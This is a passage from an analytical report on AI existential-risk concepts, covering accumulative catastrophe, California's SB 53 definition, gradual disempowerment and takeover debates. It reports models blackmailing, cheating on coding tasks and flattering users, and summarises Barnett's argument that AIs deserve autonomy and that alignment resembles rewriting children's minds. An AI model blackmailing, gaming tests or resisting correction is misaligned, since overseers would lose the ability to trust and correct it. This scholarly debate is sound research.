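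A nuclear war or an engineered plague could perhaps kill everyone, although the story mentions pathogens only as background and doesn't use them in the collapse. But the catastrophe would then come from a sudden, large-scale event, which the accumulated harms would have made more likely or harder to survive.

Counting those harms as a contribution to existential risk would still be reasonable. If they raised the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending war from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, AI would be responsible for the extra 0.2 percentage points. But a forecaster who already includes those points under "war" should not add them again under "accumulative risk".

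Interpreting "unrecoverable" loosely can also dilute the concept. *Sequence summary*, an EA Forum post about how civilisations might recover from setbacks, points out that on a probabilistic definition we might already be in an unrecoverable state. It describes a model in which even the 2008 financial crisis carries some risk of premature extinction. If "unrecoverable" covered any event that made long-term success somewhat less likely, it would include ordinary recessions.

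Kasirzadeh herself offers a weaker label, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which suits her story better. Someone can accept that small harms might combine into a worldwide disaster without believing that humanity would never recover. "Catastrophic" is broader here than "existential", so her case for catastrophic risk does not establish existential risk.

### Whether anyone could see it coming

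Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track or predict. She calls the complexity an advantage, because a model that includes interactions between domains is more realistic than the paperclip story and can guide more targeted monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Researchers would also simulate how different harms interact.

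However, a realistic model isn't necessarily usable. Kasirzadeh leaves later research to find the critical thresholds, the early warning signals and a way to calculate how small risks combine. In the simple model above, an estimate of *r* accurate to within 0.1 would not distinguish a society at 0.85 from one at 1.05. At 0.85, one failure leads to about seven in total, while at 1.05 a cascade could spread until everything had failed.

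Her two replies are also in tension. She suggests validating the simulations partly against historical data, but she answers the objection about past collapses by saying that the modern world differs from the societies that collapsed. To the extent that she is right, those collapses are a poor test of her simulations. Smaller modern failures, such as blackouts and market crashes, would be better evidence about how disruption spreads, but nearly all of them ended in recovery.

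Monitors would also have to know what to look for. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the social effects of a technology emerge from complex interactions with people and are hard to predict from the technology alone. Most observers did not expect the spread of AI companions or the cases that the press calls "AI psychosis", a harm connected with chatbots that flatter users. A monitoring network designed a few years earlier would probably not have included either.

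Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. This modest claim may be true, but until someone specifies the thresholds, there is little basis for saying how likely the collapse is, or how likely it is to be permanent.

### Ord's single decisive event

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as an explicit supporter of the decisive view. Ord uses "catastrophe" in what he calls its usual sense, a single decisive event, and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He writes that an existential catastrophe must be the moment when humanity failed.

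It is debatable whether this is the usual sense. *The Economics of Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1996) discusses the AIDS epidemic as a case in which many people's separate actions produced a collectively bad outcome. So economists applied the word "catastrophe" to accumulating harms well before the dispute about AI.

Ord's restriction excludes some cases that Bostrom's definition could include. Suppose three unrelated disasters each permanently destroy a fifth of humanity's remaining potential. Together they destroy about 49 per cent of the potential humanity had before the first disaster, which is arguably drastic, but no single disaster is decisive.

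In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, by contrast, the early disruptions make society fragile but don't themselves destroy any of humanity's potential. That potential is lost when society collapses. Ord's decisive event could therefore be the collapse, or it could be the last moment when people might have prevented it, since Ord dates a catastrophe to the time when humanity loses its chance to act.

A decisive event doesn't have to be sudden, either. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts from a definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction, and a species can die out over centuries. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, another EA Forum post, observes that some existential catastrophes would involve no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage. It cites Ord's examples of dystopias that most of their inhabitants want,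 such as a world that permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion.

In Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, catastrophe is both sudden and decisive, while the sentences she quotes from Ord require only that it be decisive. The two may disagree less than her contrast suggests. If so, the accumulative hypothesis departs less from the older concept, which weakens the charge of dilution but also makes the hypothesis less new.

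### A dispute about survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the danger from AI by considering four ways humanity might survive it. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

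Their "existential risk" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They deliberately exclude "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much personal freedom. Their definition seems stricter than Carlsmith's, which a permanent loss of political power would probably meet.

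Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, used Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that AI might remain dangerous even if it stops getting more powerful, because its widespread use in politics, business and the armed forces could weaken society. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen when many connected banks gradually lose their resilience and a shock then exposes the weakness, even if no single bank is powerful enough to manipulate the world economy.

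She also doubted that accidents would warn people in time. Cappelen and his co-authors had suggested that campaigners could use an AI accident to win support for a ban. But before the 2008 crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so individual problems didn't lead to stricter rules even as reserves fell. Vredenburgh therefore recommended something like the stress tests that central banks now use to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Because these tests can be run before an accident happens, they address the tracking problem better than counting incidents does, though nobody has yet developed an equivalent for whole societies.

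Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model already allows for slow catastrophes because it covers thousands of years. They would not call it a technical plateau if fairly weak AI systems caused extinction over several centuries, because those systems would have turned out to be powerful enough to do so.

The reply keeps their four categories consistent, but it makes a technical plateau harder to identify. Even if scientists established that AI had stopped improving, nobody could call it a technical plateau without also knowing that existing systems would not slowly ruin society. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that scientific barriers keep AI weak, and that weak AI would still have a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Then only 18 of the 20 percentage points count as survival through a technical plateau. The larger the second probability, the more Vredenburgh's point changes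 their estimates.

Vredenburgh wanted to widen the range of outcomes that count as existential, as well as the routes to them. She argued that the term should cover a future in which competition for resources leaves people with extremely low well-being. Cappelen and colleagues did not insist on their own definition and said that the choice depends on what is useful, but they doubted that this future was likely. They asked why AI systems that had taken enough resources to leave people barely able to live would not take the rest.

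That argument applies to AI systems that deliberately compete with people. It is weaker against Kasirzadeh's scenario, where people might end up poor because their institutions broke down, with no AI deciding how much to leave them.

The two sides also disagreed about the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies that are too likely to cause very serious harm. Suppose the principle forbids any risk above 5 per cent, and each year of AI deployment adds 0.2 percentage points. The total would pass the limit in the 26th year, though no single year would violate the principle on its own. Vredenburgh pointed out that the principle doesn't specify whether policymakers should judge each year separately or all of them together. If they judge each year separately, they may never act, even after the total risk passes 5 per cent.

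Cappelen and colleagues answered that an ideal decision-maker would add up the risk and impose a ban when the total reached the limit. This year's deployment makes next year's more likely, so its indirect effects should count too. They agreed that real politicians would struggle to apply the principle, and that a ban in Europe alone would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. The disagreement is therefore mostly about ideal policy, and neither side expects governments to notice an accumulating risk without help.

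### Similar harms without the existential label

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a different conclusion about accumulating harms, arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general technologies did, and remain under human control. If so, they write, the risks that arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends become far more important than catastrophic ones. AI would amplify society's existing instabilities.

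Narayanan and Kapoor write that this shift in focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they contrast accumulating harms with catastrophic risks, and consider the accumulating harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They compare these harms to those of the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and inequality, and stimulated the rise of socialism. Those harms lasted for generations, but people eventually reduced many of them through politics, so the comparison suggests a grave problem from which society can recover.

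They also expect AI to spread slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous, whereas Kasirzadeh imagines "rapid and unmanaged deployment" from the late 2020s. If they are right, hospitals and power companies will have more time to find faults. Slower adoption there would not prevent the whole scenario, since much of its background damage comes from propaganda, household devices and lost jobs.

The practical recommendations overlap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which defends the normal-technology view, argues that trying to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It prefers resilience, which distributes defences across society. Kasirzadeh also wants central control of the most advanced AI, but the distributed monitoring she proposes serves much the same purpose as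 resilience. A government could therefore work on these harms without deciding whether they are existential, unless it had to compare them with other priorities.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, uses "catastrophic" in yet another sense. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

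The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

The required harm is far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Fifty-one people are about one in every 160 million people worldwide. The July draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), so legislators adjusted the number as they negotiated. The law uses its definition to decide what companies must assess and report. A low threshold makes sense for that purpose, but it is not a judgement about humanity's potential.

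SB 53 sets a lower bar than Kasirzadeh for how severe the harm must be, but it is much stricter about how the harm comes about. If a model contributed to 40 incidents that each caused 100 million dollars of damage, the total would be 4 billion dollars, but none of the incidents would meet the law's threshold, which applies to each one separately. Kasirzadeh does count harm that accumulates over many smaller events, as long as the eventual outcome is extreme.

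The grammar leaves some doubt about whether the single-incident condition applies to deaths as well as to property damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) labels the deaths and injuries (a) and the property damage (b), and puts the words about a single incident after (b). On a strict reading, the condition would then apply only to property damage. But the three kinds of behaviour are part of the same phrase, so the law would also cover deaths that had nothing to do with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The legislators listed those behaviours so carefully that they probably meant them to apply to both deaths and property damage.

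If so, most of Kasirzadeh's story would fall outside the definition. Lost jobs, polluted public debate and self-censorship don't arise from a single incident. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which could include some surveillance. The attack on the power grids, which triggers the collapse, might qualify, but only if a sufficiently advanced model carried it out without meaningful human oversight or escaped someone's control. If criminals directed the model throughout, the attack might not count either.

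SB 53 requires a small part of the monitoring that Kasirzadeh proposes. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and from January 2027 the office must publish anonymized annual summaries. These summaries could reveal a pattern across serious incidents, but they will not record harms that build up without a serious incident.

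## 2025: gradual disempowerment and the objection from ordinary decline

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which the economy may boom and public services may improve while people lose control of both. AI replaces people as workers, officials, artists and companions because it is better or cheaper, and this can happen without any AI seeking power. Critics replied that groups often lose relative influence as economies grow, and that their members may be no worse off as a result.

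### The argument, premise by premise

The paper makes six core claims. The version below divides them a little differently, so that each disputed step has its own number.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but these institutions also have to serve people because they cannot work without human labour and thought.
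2. AI will replace people in almost all of this work, because firms and states that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce one another.
5. The loss will eventually become irreversible.
6. Losing this influence permanently would destroy most of humanity's potential, and might leave people without the means to live.
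7. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 6 links lost influence to catastrophe. The first five premises could all be true of a future in which people are permanently powerless but live very well.

The case for the first three premises starts from how much institutions now depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and used machines as its security force, would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

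Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports premise 3 better than premise 6. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on their citizens but given them little say in politics. A state that does not need its people may neglect them, as the paper warns, or keep them comfortable and ignore their opinions.

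*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 post, criticizes premise 1, pointing out that the argument needs present institutions to serve people well enough for people to correct them. If the paper overestimates how well institutions serve people, the rest of its argument needs to be reconsidered. People would then have less to lose from AI, but they would also be less able to stop the decline.

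For premise 4, suppose that automation ends wages and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

The paper's reason for premise 5 is that oppressive governments have always needed people to run them, and have tended to fall when they could not meet basic human needs. If AI did the work and the policing, strikes would not halt the work and revolts would fail. A catastrophe without a dominant power requires this kind of explanation, which, unlike Christiano's comparison with 100 billion employees, does not assume that the AIs are on the same side.

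### Two versions of the sixth premise

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If this drives people to extinction or keeps them permanently destitute, it is an existential catastrophe by any definition philosophers have used.

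Under relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but lose their share of influence. The paper says that even if living standards never fell below today's, this would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because almost all economic activity might serve goals that mean nothing to people. The charge of dilution is most plausible here, since nobody in this future has to be worse off than people are now.

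The paper treats a permanent loss of human share in the economy as catastrophic in itself, but not necessarily the same loss in culture. Its example of relative disempowerment is the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, although their cultures are marginal in the states where they live. It calls such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", and its main concern is that people would be less able to steer culture away from harmful ideas. The example is an odd choice for a mild outcome, because those peoples became marginal through conquest and dispossession.

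### What happened to the aristocrats

A common reply to such fears is that humans will own the AI economy and live on the proceeds. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputed this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite. He pointed to the landowning aristocrats who, before the Industrial Revolution, held almost all the capital in most societies and controlled their politics. They were well placed to finance the factories and railways and stay in charge, but within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role.

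Millidge thought humans could lose their position much as aristocrats did during industrialization. Aristocrats owned land, but factories earned far more. They could not buy shares across the whole economy, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders had trouble investing in. Industrialists knew better than landlords what a site was worth to them, so they kept much of the gain. Owners also have little control over the managers who run their companies, and would have less over managers who were faster and cleverer than they were.

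He added that small losses compound, so if even 1 per cent of the value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the incumbents' share must shrink geometrically. That is true, but how fast it shrinks depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy keeps doubling, human and AI capital earn the same return, and a fixed part of the gains on human capital goes to AIs. With a leak of 1 per cent, the human share would take about 460 doublings to fall to 10 per cent, which is more growth than the physical universe could hold. With a leak of 50 per cent, it would take eight. Millidge suspected that newcomers today capture more than half of the value from growth.

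After those eight doublings, the economy is 256 times as large, and humans own about 26 times what they started with. A leak of this kind lowers their share without making them poorer. Millidge expected people to live much better during such a transition than they do now. He added in a footnote that it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than to have been a powerful lord several centuries ago. He thought humanity's long-run survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete and how far they seek the same resources as we do.

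Readers of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a later copy of the essay on a discussion forum, disagreed about what happened to past aristocracies. One said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the many landowners who lost their estates to conquest, land reform or revolution. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, about 2 per cent of its population, and very few of their descendants can be living on rent from the family land. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how the typical aristocrat fared.

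### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, borrowed the analogy but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he argued that aristocrats lost their dominance but mostly kept their comforts. The wealth of the Industrial Revolution was mostly new and did not come at their expense. Some of them invested in industry and did very well, and many who did not still lived better than their ancestors. Humans could likewise end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth, prestige and authority and still be far richer than they are today.

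Barnett was defending only what he calls peaceful disempowerment, which excludes cases where AIs steal humanity's wealth or heat the atmosphere until people die. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that a loss of relative influence is catastrophic in itself. But it leaves open how likely the peaceful version is, so someone who expects AIs to price people out of food can still agree with him about the peaceful case.

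The other half of his argument is moral. We let children grow up, pursue their own goals and sometimes become powerful, and we do not count this as a loss to their parents' generation. Barnett sees no reason to treat a sophisticated AI differently merely because it isn't biological. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer their children to serve them, and who rewrite the mind of any child who develops other wishes. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks AI alignment, as researchers usually describe it, is uncomfortably similar. He doubts that advanced AIs would all want something as dull as paperclips. He thinks their minds may be as rich as ours, and that an AI with meaningful preferences matters morally.

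If this is right, it affects the definition of existential catastrophe as well as the forecast. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include AIs. The AI-run galaxy in Bales's example might then realise that life's potential if the AIs flourished, but it could be a nearly total loss under a definition that counts only what humans achieve or enjoy. Most of the disagreement about relative disempowerment would remain even if everyone agreed about what would happen.

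One reader asked whether Barnett's argument amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" The reader added that if people change their values until they approve of the winner, they could as easily learn to approve of anything. This objection weakens Barnett's prediction that his view will become more popular, because a world that AIs controlled would probably contain many minds that approved of AI control, whether or not it had been a good idea. It does not answer the claim that AIs might already deserve concern on the same grounds as people do.

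### Trade, law and the growth of capital

Barnett's critics also attacked the practical half of the objection, asking what humans would have to sell once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that humans could live on what they own, such as land, businesses and shares, just as retired people live on savings, pensions and investments.

That answer depends on someone enforcing property law. Barnett argued that the law could protect humans from AIs, just as it already protects each person from the rest of society, which could easily kill them and take their possessions. A critic asked in response whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

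Barnett's comparison with individuals is weaker than it looks. The judges and police officers who protect one person's savings need the same laws to protect their own, and most of them expect to grow old, whereas AIs would not expect to become human. AIs might still leave human property alone out of self-interest, because taking it would give every weaker group of AIs reason to fear being next. This would protect humans less if the AIs could agree on a rule that allowed them to rob only humans.

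The critic who brought up chimpanzees also doubted that capital owned by humans would grow as fast as capital that AIs managed for themselves. If it grew more slowly, AIs would end up owning nearly everything. Like Millidge's leak, a lower return would reduce the human share of wealth while human wealth kept rising.

A commenter on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* questioned whether AIs would gain wealth at all. The commenter argued that aristocrats lost their share of wealth because other people saved their wages. But AIs are easy to copy, so competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, and humans, who would start with all the wealth, would keep it. Barnett thought AIs might earn more than that before they saturated the labour market. He also thought AIs could become independent of human owners if developers failed to align them, if an AI went on serving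 a billionaire's wishes after the billionaire died, or if people created independent AIs on purpose, much as they have children.

### When a smaller share is a catastrophe

In an example invented for this report, humans begin by owning all the world's wealth, which is 100 units. AI then raises the total to 10,000 units, while the human share falls to 10 per cent. Humans now own 1,000 units, ten times as much as before. If producers can make more of everything these humans want, the humans are much better off, and Barnett is right about them.

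Suppose there is also a resource that nobody can make more of, such as farmland, and that feeding everyone takes a fifth of it. If all the farmland accounts for 10 per cent of total wealth, it is worth 1,000 units, and the fifth that people need costs 200, which they can easily afford. But AI may make almost everything else cheap. If farmland comes to account for 60 per cent of total wealth, it is worth 6,000 units, and the fifth that people need costs 1,200. They have only 1,000, so they cannot buy enough food even though they are, on paper, ten times as rich as their ancestors.

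The general rule is that people can secure what they need only if

*s* ≥ *n* × *f*

where *s* is the human share of wealth, *n* is the fraction of the resource that people need, and *f* is the resource's value as a fraction of total wealth. Total wealth does not appear in the rule, so growth alone cannot help. When a resource is in fixed supply, relative wealth decides how much of it a group gets.

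| Version of the example | Human wealth | Cost of the land people need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed resource | 1,000 | – | Ten times as rich |
| Farmland is 10% of total wealth | 1,000 | 200 | Everyone can eat |
| Farmland is 60% of total wealth | 1,000 | 1,200 | Not everyone can eat |

Even the first version can become a disaster if what humans own is insecure. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that humans lose their 1,000 units for good, because AIs seize them or a government stops enforcing the law. The chance that humans still have them is about 36 per cent after 50 years and about 13 per cent after 100. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf compared people in a future without wages to pensioners, who may starve if their pensions disappear.

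A permanent relative decline is therefore an existential catastrophe if people's share is too small to buy the fixed resources they need to survive, or so insecure that they will eventually lose it. It is also an existential catastrophe if people would otherwise have had a vastly better future and the AIs do nothing of value with the resources that would have made it possible. We can't tell which of these is true from the human share alone. Kulveit and colleagues assert that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms, but they don't estimate how much people need or what it would cost, and their argument about extinction depends on both.

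### Davidson's critique

Barnett expects humans to lose most of their relative power and does not mind. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize control, doubted that humans as a whole would lose that power. The post is a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, but several of the paper's authors replied to it.

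Davidson accepted that human wages would disappear, but argued that if AIs own nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition may keep them near the cost of the AIs' computing power, and governments can tax the rest. People with money would also keep a good deal of control over culture, because even if AIs produced most of the films and companions, humans would choose which to pay for. He saw no competitive reason for AIs to own capital, because a person could tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the profits.

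This would leave power with a minority of humans. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that investors increasingly make their gains in private companies that ordinary savers cannot buy into. They think that under full automation, essentially only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Such a future could subject billions of people to domination in Bales's sense without disenfranchising humanity as a species.

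Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding power. He thought there were coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment, but guessed that they were a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If he is right, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slow route to disasters that people already worried about and does not lower the standard for catastrophe.

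### Whether owners would stay in control

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the paper needed another premise. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argued that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because anyone who insists on supervising them will lose to competitors who don't. The AIs need not be misaligned, disobey their instructions or work together against people. He thought Tyler Cowen's response to the paper, *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), wrongly assumed that humans would own every AI and therefore control it.

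Davidson's example of the unsupervised investor shows that the extra premise is not enough. Owners may give up every decision and still receive the benefits, as the client of a good fund manager does. One reader of Millidge's essay compared fully aligned AI to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position. The dispute is over whether unsupervised AIs would remain that loyal.

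Kulveit replied that "aligned" can mean different things. He thought gradual disempowerment could still happen if it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. Only a much stronger kind of alignment, in which AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, would rule it out.

He gave the example of AI in government. If the systems serve the government as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that no human has really made. If they serve the president personally, the country is on its way to dictatorship. He also did not expect formal power to remain real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how much they raise or where the money goes. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why an AI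 that served the state would abandon the state's declared purpose of protecting its people.

The royal example may fit AI takeover better than gradual disempowerment. A commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs, having seen what happened in France, gave up their remaining powers before anyone attacked them.

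Kulveit's point about culture is harder to answer with money, because culture forms the consumer preferences that economists usually take as given. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore change what people want to buy. The same commenter recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because few writers were as witty. The commenter was more hopeful about AI because supporters of human control, even if they paid for only 1 per cent of what AIs wrote, might make it about as entertaining as the rest. People could then choose the side they preferred.

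Another of the paper's authors complained that Davidson had treated the economy in isolation, when its argument was that losses in one area cause losses in another. Davidson answered that influence in one area could equally protect influence in the others, since people start with a good deal of influence in all three. Premise 4, that the three areas are connected, doesn't by itself show which of these effects will be stronger.

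### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. He imagined several rival blocs containing about 20 leading AI companies, whose models hundreds of smaller firms adapt. The AIs don't seek power, but they spend part of their effort on pointless goals of their own. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, even though more than 99 per cent of what they produce goes towards those goals.

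People adopt beliefs that excuse this. They come to think an AI that wants paperclips has as much right to resources as anyone else, or they stop caring what happens in 20 years. Some take up "successionism", the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that give warnings. A shrinking minority sees what is happening, but others take its warnings as insults.

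The people in charge fail to stop it because there are hundreds of them and they distrust one another. Technology does not solve this problem, because one country's AI cannot confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, and the other country refuses to allow that for fear of spying. Nobody has a strong selfish reason to give way, since no one is about to die.

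In this story, humans hand over nearly all their influence and the resources of the universe go to waste. Davidson found it harder to believe that everyone would die, because people would then try much harder to cooperate. His best case therefore relies on the half of premise 6 about potential. The outcome is a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense because the AIs' goals are worthless, which Barnett doubts. If those AIs were living good lives instead of making paperclips, the same events might amount to humanity's replacement by worthy successors, and the people left behind might be comfortable.

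Davidson also considered a version in which researchers know how to align AI. Companies might still sell flattering systems because truthful ones embarrass them, and eventually they might believe their own advertising. People who wanted the truth could protect their own wealth, but if they held less than 1 per cent of the total, they might be outvoted on how to use the rest. He found both stories more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes of belief unlikely, especially if people stopped dying of old age and older generations kept their influence.

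One author offered a simpler mechanism. Some people might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI take over afterwards. Each bargain would put pressure on everyone else, because even people who cared about the distant future would have to stay competitive until then. No AI would have to deceive anybody, but enough powerful people would have to care little about what happens after that century and find the bargain more profitable than using an AI that would go on serving them.

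### Whether the problem can wait

Davidson's last objection was that gradual disempowerment would happen slowly enough for people to study it and respond, with much better AI to help them, whereas by the time a coup or a hostile AI becomes obvious, it may be too late to act. He saw this as a reason to leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later.

Waiting is sensible only if people will still be able to act when the evidence arrives. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so a government watching wages might see them rise until shortly before the collapse. The paper on token taxes argues that legislators need to pass such taxes while governments still depend on workers, because legislators may not want to afterwards. Neither argument shows that people will soon lose the chance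 to act, but both give a reason to prepare some measures before the damage is visible.

Governments and the public may also fail to notice disempowerment. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines a 2049 in which governments rescue industries on the point of collapse but overlook the slow decline in people's economic role. Elections continue, and representatives approve what the algorithms recommend. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never notice a cultural loss at all, because culture forms the preferences by which they judge it. A change caused by AI would feel like a change in what they wanted. That could explain why nobody resisted, but it also means that the harm has to be measured by something other than people's satisfaction.

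Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. His criticism applies to premises 3 to 5, because people who saw themselves losing influence might fight to keep institutions dependent on them.

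The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider regulation and protest and give reasons why both might fail. But they don't show that the pressure to automate would be stronger than the opposition to it, and they don't try to measure either. Jedlička expects serious social conflict as AI spreads and does not promise that opposition would end well. He thinks people's expectations of advanced AI could cause some of the worst disruption before the technology itself arrives.

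## From late 2025: whether the wider claims can be tested

Critics can fairly ask what observation would count against gradual disempowerment. However, the best-known complaint that predictions of AI catastrophe are untestable is about the older account, in which AI takes over suddenly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics have a stake in the argument because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and people have told them that their work will destroy the world.

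### The complaint about sudden takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues want a theory about training to predict something about the systems that developers are training now. They do not demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

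Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from current systems in an online appendix. Models have resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks and flattered their users, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do these things too, so the evidence fits "human drives" better than alien ones. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

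If Barnett and colleagues are right about this, the theory is falsifiable after all, because it makes a prediction about current systems that has failed. Their complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence is more consistent with calling the theory unfalsifiable. They say the two did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would make them friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along. That would be a fault in how Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory, since someone else could hold it and count friendly language models against it.

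The two sides also disagree about how strongly friendly behaviour suggests that a model is really friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very weak evidence, because developers repeatedly trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do the same. But nobody trained the colleague to look generous, and friendly behaviour is weaker evidence when somebody has selected for it. It is still some evidence, because the training may have made the friendliness real.

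In the EA Forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one reader objected that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the behaviour they describe might appear only in very capable systems. The reader added that when researchers produce this behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another reader thought it didn't matter whether an AI's preferences were alien, since a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Someone replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The new argument keeps their conclusion but replaces a premise that critics had attacked, much as people did in 2019 when they stopped assuming a sudden jump.

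### What an "or" does to a claim

Testability was therefore a problem before anyone widened the concept of catastrophe, but widening it could still have made the problem worse. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, held that the more a claim rules out, the more informative it is about the world and the less likely it is to be true. Adding an "or" to a claim has the opposite effect, because "A or B" is at least as probable as "A" and rules out less.

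Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees three possibilities for the period up to 2100.

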